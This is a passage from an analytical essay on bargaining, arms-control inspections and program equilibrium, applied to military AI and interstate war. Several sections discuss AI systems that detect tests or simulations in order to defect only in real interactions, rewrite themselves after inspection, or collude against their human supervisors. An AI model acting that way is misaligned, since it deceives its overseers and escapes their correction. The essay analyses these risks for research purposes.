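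Iraq also planned to resume those programmes once sanctions had ended. An inspector who reported in 1997 that Iraq had stopped would have been right, but the report would have been little guide to what Iraq would be doing in 2005. Only inspections that continued indefinitely could have reassured Washington, but Saddam had most reason to fear inspections of that kind.

Coe and Vaynman believe that enough inspectors could have established whether Iraq had a programme, whereas Debs and Monteiro thought that no inspection could prove the absence of one. Coe and Vaynman point to the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion and established what had happened. It could do so because the government that had obstructed inspectors no longer existed.

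An AI that plans a state's military operations is close to the worst case in the theory. The trade-off is harsher when the thing inspectors must check is small, quick to change, similar to civilian products and located among other secrets. A's AI has all of these features. If B's engineers can examine the weights, they may be able to steal them or find inputs that confuse the AI in battle.

Saddam's palaces contained other secrets, but he could reveal with little risk that he had no nuclear programme. Revealing a military AI's disposition is riskier because the disposition is itself useful to an adversary. If B learns that A's AI will never fire first, B can move its troops up to A's border without fear of being shot at. An inspection that gives B's ministers better evidence of the AI's disposition therefore also gives B's generals more useful military information.

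Coe and Vaynman suggest using an outside monitor that reveals only whether the inspected state is complying. Harack's proposed data centre, which A and B would oversee together, could do this by computer. This would protect A's weights and battle plans, which are most of what A has to lose. But B would still learn whether A complies, and knowing that A follows a rule against firing first would also show B how far it can push A.

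### Limiting the shift instead

If B wants to attack because of a coming shift in power, A could make the shift smaller. Rising states sometimes do this by accepting a demilitarised zone or abandoning an arms programme, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why they don't do it more often. He shows that when both sides have complete information and can negotiate over the things that determine their power, shifts in power never lead to war.

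In the preventive-war example, A would agree to build only part of the computing it had planned, so that its chance of winning rises to 0.45 instead of 0.8. B then prefers peace, as long as A leaves it most of the good this year. From next year A takes 0.55 a year. This agreement is worth 5 to A, compared with 3 from the war that the full build-up would have provoked. B's engineers have to count chips rather than judge the character of any person or AI.

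This also gives B more time to notice and respond, perhaps a year or more if A would have to build new data centres before it could break out. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting computing power for military AI alone, which would spare the civilian economy. They think computing power may be more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally, but they present this as an untested hypothesis. This limit would also require inspectors to tell military computing from civilian computing, a distinction that negotiators could not settle for aircraft. A limit on all computing would be easier to check but far more expensive.

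Any such limit is also a bargain over future power, which Powell counts as a commitment problem itself, and next year A will have the same reason as before to want 0.8. A limit on power therefore still requires inspection and punishment, but it gives inspectors something larger and slower-moving to watch, which may be enough to deter a broken promise.

A limit on A's chips may not be enough for long, because the power A gets from a given number of chips keeps growing. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result each year. Three years after A and B agree on a limit, A can do what would once have taken eight times as many chips, without breaking any rule. The two states would have to lower the limit every year, and each time A would negotiate with the strength it had gained since the last agreement.

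## What arms agreements and experiments show

A limit on computing power would hold down A's strength whatever its ministers intended. In 2015 Iran accepted a similar limit on enriched uranium and the centrifuges that produce it. International inspectors reported for years that Iran was complying, but the agreement still broke down. This makes it a useful test of how much it helps to know that a rival is complying today.

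### What Iran agreed to

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that bombs and most reactors need. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising that share. Power stations typically need uranium enriched to a few percent, and bombs need about 90 percent. The agreement, whose text appears in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, limited Iran for 15 years to enriching uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keeping less than 300 kilograms of it. For ten years, Iran could install no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of an old type, at its main plant. In return, the UN, the European Union and the United States would lift their nuclear sanctions.

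The limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to gather enough material for one weapon. According to the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, this rose from two or three months to 12 months or more. Iran had shipped 25,000 pounds of enriched uranium abroad and removed two thirds of its centrifuges. It could keep 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, about a quarter of the amount needed, once enriched further, for one weapon, according to *Section 3* of the guide to the agreement by the Arms Control Association, an American research group. Other governments would therefore have months to respond to a breach, even if they didn't know what Iran's leaders wanted.

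The negotiators also agreed in advance on the response to a breach. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a resolution, so Russia or China could have blocked an ordinary proposal to bring sanctions back. Instead, once a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned automatically, so a permanent member that wanted them back needed only to veto the resolution. The governments of 2015 thus left later governments unable to protect Iran from this penalty.

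Iran had no comparable protection. The United States promised "best efforts in good faith" to sustain the agreement, and its administration agreed not to bring back sanctions, as far as the separate powers of president and Congress allowed. Iran could only warn that it would treat new sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium but had no way to determine what the next U.S. president would do.

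### The American exit

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA). The next day Yukiya Amano, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carried out the inspections, confirmed that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments (UN News, *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’*, 2018). The IAEA reported that month that Iran had 123.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, below the limit of about 202 kilograms (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Report Confirms Iran’s Compliance with the JCPOA*). The agreement gave the limit as 300 kilograms, which included the other elements in the uranium compound. Diplomats told reporters that one inspection in April had gone "down to the wire", but a senior diplomat said there had been no problem (Israel Hayom, 2018).

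In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Trump (2018) argued that "even if Iran fully complies" it could soon be close to a bomb. The deal's limits had end dates, which he called "totally unacceptable". He did not claim that Iran had broken the terms, but he complained that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter many important places, including military sites. He also cited documents that Israel had taken from Iran as proof that Iran had lied about wanting only peaceful nuclear energy.

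A declining state in Fearon's model would reason in the same way. Iran would earn money from trade while it complied, and once the limits expired it could expand its programme without breaking any promise. But the expiry dates had been set in 2015, and the previous American government knew them when it signed. Iran also had not grown dangerously strong by the time the United States left in 2018. It did not have enough uranium for a single bomb, according to a New York Times review summarised in Ynet's *Trump claims nuclear deal exit stopped Iran bomb, but facts say otherwise*.

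The United States left the Iran nuclear deal after the White House had changed hands, and the exit advanced a Trump campaign promise, as Sherman, Greenberg and Kruzel (2018) pointed out in *Trump withdraws U.S. from the Iran nuclear deal*. The expected shift in power gave Trump an argument for leaving, but the change of government probably better explains the timing. This was a type shift, a change in a state's aims, and it happened in the United States, which was not the state being inspected. Even if Iran had been able to verify the intentions of everyone in the Obama administration in 2015, it would have found that they meant to keep the agreement.

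A would face the same danger if it accepted limits on its AI in exchange for trade or territory. Even if B's engineers confirmed every month that A was complying, B could still break its side of the deal after its next election.

### From compliance to war

Iran kept to the main limits for about a year. The Arms Control Association reported that Iran had 174.1 kilograms of enriched uranium on 20 May 2019, which was under the limit. A year later it had 1,571.6 kilograms, enriched to as much as 4.5 percent, according to the International Crisis Group. By the Association's measure, this was nearly enough for two weapons if enriched further.

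In the repeated game, a state has little reason to keep to a treaty once the other side has stopped delivering the benefits. Iran's conduct is consistent with that, and it could change course quickly because it had kept its engineers and stored many of its surplus centrifuges. By February 2025 it had 275 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put its breakout time at a week or less, not counting the time needed to build the weapon. The 30-day sanctions procedure was much shorter than the earlier breakout time of a year, but by then Iran could have produced enough material for a weapon before the procedure ended.

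In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged its enrichment plants, except for a newly declared one at Isfahan that inspectors have still not seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily until the bombing. Their good information about the declared uranium did not prevent the attack, and may have contributed to it by showing how large the stock had become.

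The attack resembles a preventive war, since both attackers wanted to stop Iran from gaining a weapon that would have made it much harder to coerce. But it isn't a pure case, because Iran's intentions were hidden. Iran denied that it wanted a bomb, and inspecting centrifuges couldn't show what its leaders had decided. If they had decided against a bomb, proof of this might have delayed the attack. Even then, Israel could have feared that they would change their minds, with only a week's work left on the uranium.

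The war also left inspectors knowing much less. Iran kept them out of the bombed sites, and by November 2026 the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. A second war had begun on 28 February that year, and in September the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for breaching its obligations, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. In 2018 the world had known fairly well how much enriched uranium Iran possessed, but broken commitments had since created an information problem.

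Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. Whether or not that is fair, Iran may be refusing access out of the same fear Saddam Hussein had. The agency therefore cannot infer from the refusal alone that Iran is building a bomb.

### The automatic return of sanctions

France, Germany and Britain triggered the sanctions procedure on 28 August 2025. They had to act soon because the resolution was due to expire on 18 October, ten years after the agreement was adopted. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. *Iran* (2025), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), confirmed that the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran said that the Europeans' complaint was invalid and that it would not recognise the sanctions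 (Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*).

The procedure worked as designed, since two permanent members wanted to stop it and couldn't, but it did not get Iran to comply. The Europeans had offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, the Europeans said Iran had not seriously engaged with the offer, while Iran's foreign minister said Iran had made good proposals of its own. Iran then moved to suspend its latest arrangement with the inspectors.

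One likely reason is that Iran had little left to lose. The US had reimposed its sanctions in 2018, so compliance would have spared Iran only the additional damage from UN sanctions. In terms of the earlier game, the penalty was certain but too small compared with what Iran would have had to give up. The threat might have been much stronger in 2017, when Iran still enjoyed most of the agreement's benefits.

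### Libya and Ukraine

Libya and Ukraine gave up more than Iran did. In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to abandon his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Foreign experts soon shipped the most important nuclear equipment out of the country, and Western governments lifted sanctions and restored normal relations. In 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising, and a NATO-led coalition bombed them under a Security Council resolution authorising force to protect civilians. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. North Korea's government said the disarmament had been a trick to make Libya safe to invade.

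The 2003 bargain was probably not a trick, since nobody could have planned for the uprising then, and the leaders who made the bargain in Washington and London had left office by 2011. Nor had they clearly promised never to intervene. But Gaddafi would have faced the same problem even if they had acted in good faith. Inspectors could confirm that the centrifuge parts had left Libya, but this gave him no information about what Western governments would do eight years later.

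It is unclear whether nuclear weapons would have saved Gaddafi. Libya had bought parts for thousands of centrifuges but assembled few of them, and its engineers were struggling. Many experts doubt that it would ever have built a nuclear weapon. But it would have had eight more years to try before NATO intervened, and NATO might have hesitated to bomb a country that was close to having one. A nuclear weapon would have been of little use against the rebels themselves.

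Ukraine inherited roughly 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The Americans chose to call these promises "assurances" because they did not want to commit to fighting for Ukraine. Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022.

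Whether Ukraine gave up a usable deterrent is also disputed. Moscow controlled the launch codes, the long-range missiles were poorly suited to hitting a neighbour, and the warheads needed maintenance that Ukraine could not easily provide. Trying to take control of the weapons could have brought sanctions or a Russian attack while Ukraine was still weak. But Ukraine had skilled engineers and had built some of the missiles, so it might have gained control in time. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons, because Russia would one day be a threat and nobody else would defend it.

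If the sceptics are right about the weapons, both countries gave up less than people often suppose, so the cases are weaker evidence that disarming left them unsafe. Either way, the Russian government of 1994 may have meant its promise, and an inspector who confirmed this would have learned little about what Russia would do in 2014.

### A missile treaty that lasted

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, lasted much longer. It was in force for 31 years, from June 1988 to August 2019. It banned the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors measured neutrons to tell two types of missile apart. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the middle of 1991.

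Inspections helped at the start of the INF Treaty, when each side needed to see the other's missiles destroyed and to watch a factory that might have made more. But the treaty provided for inspections only until 2001, so they cannot by themselves explain why it lasted another 18 years.

Part of the explanation is probably that neither country had much to gain by cheating. Both kept thousands of nuclear warheads on submarines, aircraft and longer-range missiles, which could reach almost all the same targets. Both also benefited from the ban, since the American missiles in West Germany could have reached Soviet territory within minutes, and the Soviet ones threatened all of Western Europe. Once a country had destroyed its missiles, it needed years of design and flight tests to produce a new type. Its rival had a good chance of noticing the tests and would have had time to build its own missiles.

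The treaty also survived an enormous shift in power. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and Russia's army decayed, the United States could have broken the treaty with little fear of punishment. But a power shift endangers a promise only if the stronger side then wants to do what the promise forbids, and the United States had no reason to, because the threat that had brought its missiles to Europe had mostly gone.

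Later the treaty became less valuable to both countries. Russia complained that its neighbours could build missiles that it could not, and American officials came to worry about China, which had never signed the treaty and had built a large force of missiles of the kind it banned. American intelligence also detected what it took to be a Russian breach, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and, despite five years of complaints, did not give up the missile. The United States then withdrew. Iklé might have expected this outcome, because the treaty's members had no good answer to a violation.

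A treaty on A's AI would have fewer of these supports if it relied on the AI's good behaviour. A could retrain its model in a week without any flight tests, and it might gain far more than Russia did from one extra type of missile. Destroying data centres, or never building them, would be closer to what the missile treaty required.

### Experiments on broken promises

These cases are too few to measure how often inspected agreements fail, and they are not a fair sample. Libya and Ukraine are famous because disaster followed their disarmament. Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up Soviet warheads, received the same assurances in 1994, and have not been invaded. South Africa dismantled its own six bombs around 1990, and nobody attacked it. Each outcome also had several causes. The American exit from the Iran agreement in 2018 involved party politics, the agreement's expiry dates, and Iran's conduct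 in Syria and Yemen, and there is no way to test which mattered most.

In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), the political scientist Kai Quek had people play bargaining games for money in a laboratory, with payoffs that followed the structure of the formal models. Players lost money if their partner broke a promise. Quek varied whether players had private information and whether they faced a commitment problem, to separate their effects. He found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was going to shift, private information made no significant difference to the rate of conflict.

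The second result bears directly on inspection, because an ideal inspection removes private information without changing the shift in power. In Quek's games, removing private information in this way did not measurably reduce conflict, but the experiment could have missed a real effect. To use invented numbers, if removing private information lowered the rate of conflict from 60 to 50 percent, an experiment with 50 pairs of players in each group would fail to find a statistically significant difference about five times in six. The result also does not apply to disputes in which power is stable, where Fearon's theory gives hidden information a much larger role.

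The players were also individuals risking small sums. The models depend on relative payoffs, so the size of the sums should not matter in theory, but people may be more careful when a mistake would kill millions. Governments have advisers, allies and years to bargain, as well as factions that can profit from a war. These differences could make conflict more or less likely than in the laboratory.

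People also sometimes keep their word when the models predict they won't. In an experiment by Roman Sheremeta and co-authors, players could settle a conflict through a non-binding procedure, and they often accepted its outcome. They kept to it more reliably when they had paid to join, though there was more conflict overall when joining required a fee. Willingness to pay may have shown which players meant to keep their word, but a fee could not show this about A and B in Patell and Guest's model.

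In *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) had players repeatedly decide whether to challenge a rival as power shifted between them. Players fought most when economic prospects were declining and least when prospects were improving, which the researchers explain partly by reciprocity and the psychological cost of conflict. If governments behave the same way, expecting AI to make both countries richer could reduce the danger of war even if AI also shifts power between them. A state that expected only its rival to grow richer would have much less reason to put off a war.

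## Whether AI systems that read each other's code can bind their states

A computer program is predictable in principle because its text determines what it will do, unlike the future American government on which the Iran agreement depended. If A and B each left a decision to a program, and each program could read the other before acting, each side could make its good conduct depend on what its program found. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests in an interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *49*, 2026) that organisations using AI might deal with each other this way. For example, a charity could publish the code that decides its donations. In theory, this approach can solve the commitment problem completely.

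### Two programs that cooperate

Suppose A and B each choose once, at the same moment, whether to keep a treaty (cooperate) or cheat on it (defect). The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. This game is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore defects whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 1, when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

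*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) has each player submit a program instead of choosing an action directly, and a shared computer runs both programs. Each program can read the other's text. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If A handed in any other program, B's program would find the difference and defect, leaving A with 1 at best. B can't gain by switching either, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, an outcome that neither player can improve on by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because if both players hand in programs that always defect, neither can do better by switching alone. Reading each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

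Tennenholtz proves a similar result for games in general, showing that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. This would cover the earlier example of preventive war, where a treaty is worth 4 to A and 6 to B, and war is worth 3 to A and 5 to B. If each state could submit a program today that would permanently govern its conduct, both could keep the treaty, and B would have no reason to attack before A grew stronger.

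### Swapping the program after the reading

Matching programs no longer secure cooperation if each player can secretly replace its own after the computer compares the texts but before the programs act. If B keeps its program, A can switch to one that always defects and get 5 instead of 3. If A expects B to switch too, A still does better by switching, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Both players therefore switch and get 1 each, as in the original dilemma.

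Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove a general version of this. They assume that each player can always substitute a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. If neither player randomises, the only stable outcomes are then those of the original game, in which neither player reads the other's program. They apply the same reasoning to testing, which can deter cheating only if nothing distinguishes a real case from a test.

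B might be able to read the program again before acting. If it has a chance *r* of catching a swap in time to defect, swapping is worth

5(1 − *r*) + 1 × *r* = 5 − 4*r*

to A, which is less than 3 once *r* is above one half. The required chance rises with the prize. If cheating an unsuspecting B were worth 50 to A, B would have to catch about 96 percent of swaps.

Tennenholtz doesn't have to deal with swaps, because in his setting the program that the computer reads is the program it runs. He also assumes that the players' actions follow from the program's output. These assumptions are fair for the software agents he had in mind, such as those that bid for people in online auctions. A and B have no such computer, and B's ministers doubt whether the AI that A has shown them is the one that will act.

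Cryptography could help a state prove which code its AI runs. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, point out that much research on cooperation between AI systems assumes that each can prove this. Most of these researchers work for blockchain organisations, which have a commercial interest in such proofs. They describe methods for proving mathematically that a particular program produced a given output. In 2023 these methods could handle neural networks about as large as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. Sun and colleagues think the usual alternative, monitoring for breaches and penalising them, is inadequate when a few breaches could bring enormous gains. Even a perfect proof would only show B that A's AI had produced a certain order. A's forces could still ignore that order or follow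 one from another source.

If two states use programs that read each other's code, state A has to promise state B that it won't change its program, instead of promising that it won't attack. B is better off if changing the program is slower or easier to see than preparing an attack. That often won't be true of an AI model, since A may be able to retrain it in a week.

### Doing without exact copies

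The program that cooperates only with its own copy is fragile even without swaps. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld points out that both programs would defect if one contained an extra space, or if one expressed the same rule in a different order, as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Two states that build their AI separately will not produce identical files, and looser comparisons are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early programming tournament in which many entries searched their opponent's text for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

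Oesterheld's own solution, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), is a program that looks at behaviour. With a small probability, say 5 percent, it simply cooperates. Otherwise it runs the other program against itself and copies what that program does. When two such programs meet, A's runs B's, which runs A's again, and so on. Each level has a 5 percent chance of being the last, so the chain stops after about 20 levels on average. The last level cooperates, each level above copies it, and both programs end up cooperating. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5 percent of the time, so the defector averages

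0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2,

far less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

This method suits neural networks better than comparing the text of programs does, because B only has to run A's AI, not understand it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it works even against programs that are hard to interpret. But B would need a working copy of A's military AI, which few armies would hand over. The method would also fail if A's AI could detect that it was being simulated, as some models can detect that they are being tested.

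Another approach relies on proof. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell (2022) studied a program that searches every proof up to a fixed length and defects unless one of them shows that the other program will cooperate with it. When two copies meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, since neither will cooperate until it has proved that the other will.

A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. Suppose a system of logic can prove that if a statement has a proof, then the statement is true. The system can then, by the theorem, prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it has a proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can establish this from the programs' text alone, so by the theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate,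 provided they search through long enough proofs. The wording of each program no longer matters, and a defector can't exploit either program, because there is no valid proof that a defector cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues used a computer to check this result, and solved a problem that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. They considered a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. It is the cautious program with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout, so the two must do opposite things when they meet. The cautious program never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the trusting program cooperates. The cautious program gets 5 and the trusting program gets nothing, however long the proofs that both can search. A state whose AI trusted its rival by default could therefore do very badly, even though each program had the other's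 full text.

A and B might not have to choose the same method, because *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) found that programs using simulation can cooperate with programs using proof. The states might not have to reveal everything either. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies programs that receive only a single number measuring how similar the other program is to them.

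This work largely removes the need for identical texts, though nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do. But it doesn't stop A from swapping programs, because a simulation or proof applies only to the program B examined, and A gains as much as before by running a different one.

### Revealing secrets on conditions

Reading an AI's code can expose military secrets, as inspection threatened to do in Iraq. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example of a war that begins for this reason. State A's army is either strong or weak, and state B doesn't know which. A also has a weak point in one of two places. Suppose, for illustration, that B would gain 0.1 from a surprise attack on the right place and lose 0.2 from one on the wrong place. If B guessed, it would lose 0.05 on average, so it doesn't try. But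 inspectors sent to assess A's army would also discover the weak point, so a strong A keeps them out. If B thinks A is probably weak, it makes a harsh offer, and A fights if it is in fact strong.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each side submits a program that decides both what to reveal and what to do. A's program discloses A's secrets only if B's program will keep to agreed terms, which here would include leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, A's program discloses nothing and punishes B. They prove that such programs can sustain any outcome that gives each side at least what it would get if punished. One such outcome is peace on terms that reflect A's true strength.

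They also design a version that works by simulation and doesn't need exact copies. This version hides from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is running, because a program that could detect its depth could cooperate in the simulations and defect in the real interaction. The drawback is that a program that defects has a small chance of getting away with it.

This could solve the problem of the inspector who sees too much, but only if B's program governs what B does with the secret. Once B's generals know where A's weak point is, they can attack it whatever the program was going to do. This solution to an information problem depends on B already being able to make binding commitments, so it can't be the source of that ability.

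DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that each side would have to show that the code it shared governs its behaviour, and they note that the code may itself contain the secrets. One remedy they suggest is a sealed computer in which copies of the two AI systems examine each other and report only their conclusions. The computer would erase everything if a copy tried to pass on more. They describe the whole arrangement as an ideal that no present human institution or AI system can meet.

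### Whether advanced AI could make better promises than states do

Future systems might meet it. Anni Leskelä examined the prospects in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London. She defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others the same picture of its future behaviour that it has itself. She considers several ways advanced AI systems might achieve this and finds a serious weakness in each.

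The most direct way is for the systems to read each other, as in the theory above. She worries that AI is becoming less readable, because training can produce systems as hard to follow as a human brain. AI systems trained separately might also be worse at judging each other than people are, because they lack the shared evolutionary history that equipped people to do it.

If the systems can't read each other, the states might jointly build a much more powerful one to judge whether each is sincere. She doubts that even a large advantage in capability would be enough, since no human could predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain. Such a judge would also be expensive, and Sun and colleagues warn that an intermediary vouching for what others run could profit from lying. A chain of trust might be cheaper. If B can't read A's AI, a third state's AI could vouch for each to the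 other, provided both states trust it. They might do so because it shares components with one state's AI and has a long history with the other. But A and B may have no such links to a third state, since these depend on accidents of design and history.

Simple automatic devices are much easier to understand than AI systems. The Soviet Union apparently built one that could launch a nuclear counterattack based on sensor data, with little human involvement. Such a device can carry out a threat, but it's too crude to represent most treaties, and unforeseen conditions can set it off. Repeated dealings and punishment for cheating can also support a promise, but Leskelä expects them to work badly when the stakes keep rising, because a state that plans to cheat later has good reason to be honest while the stakes are low.

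She is encouraged that advanced AI may make promises more credible than threats. Most of these methods require the other side to help with the checking, and B will want to help A prove that a promise is sincere, but not that a threat is. This is also a drawback for two states, because B needs a credible threat to punish A if A cheats.

Optimists can answer some of her doubts. It may be easier to examine a neural network than to hide an intention in one. Systems that gain from being trusted might also rebuild themselves so that others can read them. The first advanced systems would then be poor at making commitments, and their successors much better. Two AI systems on the verge of war might agree to simulate it and accept the result. That would spare both sides the damage, but as with Powell's coin toss, the loser would still need a reason not to fight.

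Self-modification can also undo a commitment. An AI that can rewrite itself to become readable can presumably rewrite itself again after the inspection, or build a successor that lacks the commitment. Leskelä adds that it could start something elsewhere before opening itself to inspection, and the inspectors might never connect that activity to the AI. A more capable system might also hide things that a less capable one would miss.

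Self-modification doesn't seem to matter if an agent has bound itself in advance to act only through one particular network, since the others then need to check only that network. But the agent's promise is then only as reliable as whatever holds it to that network. Better understanding of AI could make the network easier to check, but it can't bind the agent to it.

### Binding an AI and binding its government

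Suppose the optimists are right that state A's AI can make a promise that neither it nor any successor it builds will ever break, and that state B can confirm this by reading the AI. The promise still binds only the AI. A's government has promised nothing, and it can retrain the AI or fight without it.

Companies face a similar problem when they delegate. An owner might pay a manager to keep the firm in its market at any cost, so that rivals expect fierce competition if they enter. This deters rivals only if they believe the owner won't secretly change the contract. Leskelä cites Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's point that the commitment to a delegate's new incentives must already be credible.

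In the theory of program equilibrium, the players are the people who submit the programs, and the rules bind them by letting them choose only once. Duclaux and colleagues use "program" broadly, to include company bylaws and national constitutions as well as a model's weights. In that sense, state A's program is everything that determines its conduct, including its ministers, officers, laws and budgets, but state B has read only the AI's code.

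An AI's promise would bind A's government if the government couldn't act against B without that AI. A's forces would have to be unable to fight or threaten B by any other means, whether with human planners or another model. A's government would also have to be unable to alter, deceive or replace the AI before B could respond. The promise would have to cover everything B fears, including the pressure that a stronger A could apply without fighting. Finally, B would have to know that all these conditions held, which would require inspecting A's whole military.

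A's dependence on its AI might, for a time, keep A from replacing it before B could notice and respond. If A needed eight months to replace its AI, as the Pentagon did with Claude, and B needed three months to notice and six more to respond, A would be free of the AI's promise a month before B could respond. If the replacement took two years, the promise would bind A's government well enough for most purposes, as long as B kept watching.

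B would also need all the conditions to hold together. In the earlier illustration B stayed at peace only if it was at least 78 percent confident that A's restraint would last. Suppose B is 90 percent confident of each of four conditions, given the ones before it. Its confidence in all four is then

0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.66,

and it attacks. At 95 percent each, the result is about 0.81, and it doesn't.

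A's government may not want to be bound in this way. If the AI mistook an attack by B for an exercise, nobody in A could overrule it in time. If B found a flaw in the AI, A might have no other defence. A government that fears, as the Pentagon does, that a supplier could restrict its AI is unlikely to depend permanently on an AI that can refuse its orders.

The systems might also make deals that neither government wants. The main reason Duclaux and colleagues study programs that read each other's code is that AI agents able to verify each other's intentions may collude against the people supervising them. In their experiments, the programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. A and B would want that cooperation, but if their governments couldn't override the AI systems, they also couldn't stop the systems from cooperating on something else.

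Some forms of human control over military AI, which the United States and China say they support, are compatible with a binding promise, and others are not. If no attack may happen without human approval, the AI's refusal can still be final, because the officers and the AI each hold a veto. If people must always be able to overrule the AI, its promise to B lasts only until they overrule it.

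## Restraints built into AI systems and hardware

A's government might agree to give up the power to overrule its AI if nothing else would stop B from attacking. It would need a restraint that keeps working even if A's ministers change their minds. Researchers have proposed building such restraints into AI models, the chips that run them, and weapons. B's engineers could perhaps confirm that a restraint is in place today, but B would also need to know who could remove it later, how long that would take, and whether A has other systems without the restraint that could do the same work.

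### An AI that obeys a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes an AI that carries out its state's orders except those that would breach a particular treaty. A and B would agree on the treaty's text, and each would train its government's AI to treat that text as a limit on its actions.

Suppose the treaty bans cyberattacks on electricity grids, and one of A's officers tells the AI to map the software that runs B's grid. A model that reasons in writing before it acts could first check whether the order, or its own plan for carrying it out, might breach the treaty. It would find the ban and list the plausible readings of "attack", only some of which include mapping. If the text did not settle the matter, it would consult other international law, or the rulings of a tribunal that A and B had set up, and rank the readings. Then it would estimate the chance that mapping the grid is a breach. If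 that chance was higher than the legal risk the two states had agreed to accept, it would refuse and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative. Otherwise it would go ahead.

A small accepted risk of breach can add up over many actions. If A and B set it at 5 percent, and A's AI took 1,000 actions that each came just under the limit, A could commit about fifty breaches even if its AI followed the procedure faithfully. A full legal analysis of every action would also be slow and expensive. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the AI could reserve full analysis for doubtful cases and look up how other agents had answered similar questions.

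If this worked, B's inspectors would have less need to read A's orders, because A's AI would refuse the unlawful ones. The treaty would also no longer depend on A's continued good faith. Suppose A promises B a tenth of everything it earns from AI. B may doubt that A will still pay once A is far stronger, but if the AI that handles A's accounts follows the treaty, it will keep paying. Maas and Olasunkanmi write that such promises could "potentially" become "nearly irrevocable".

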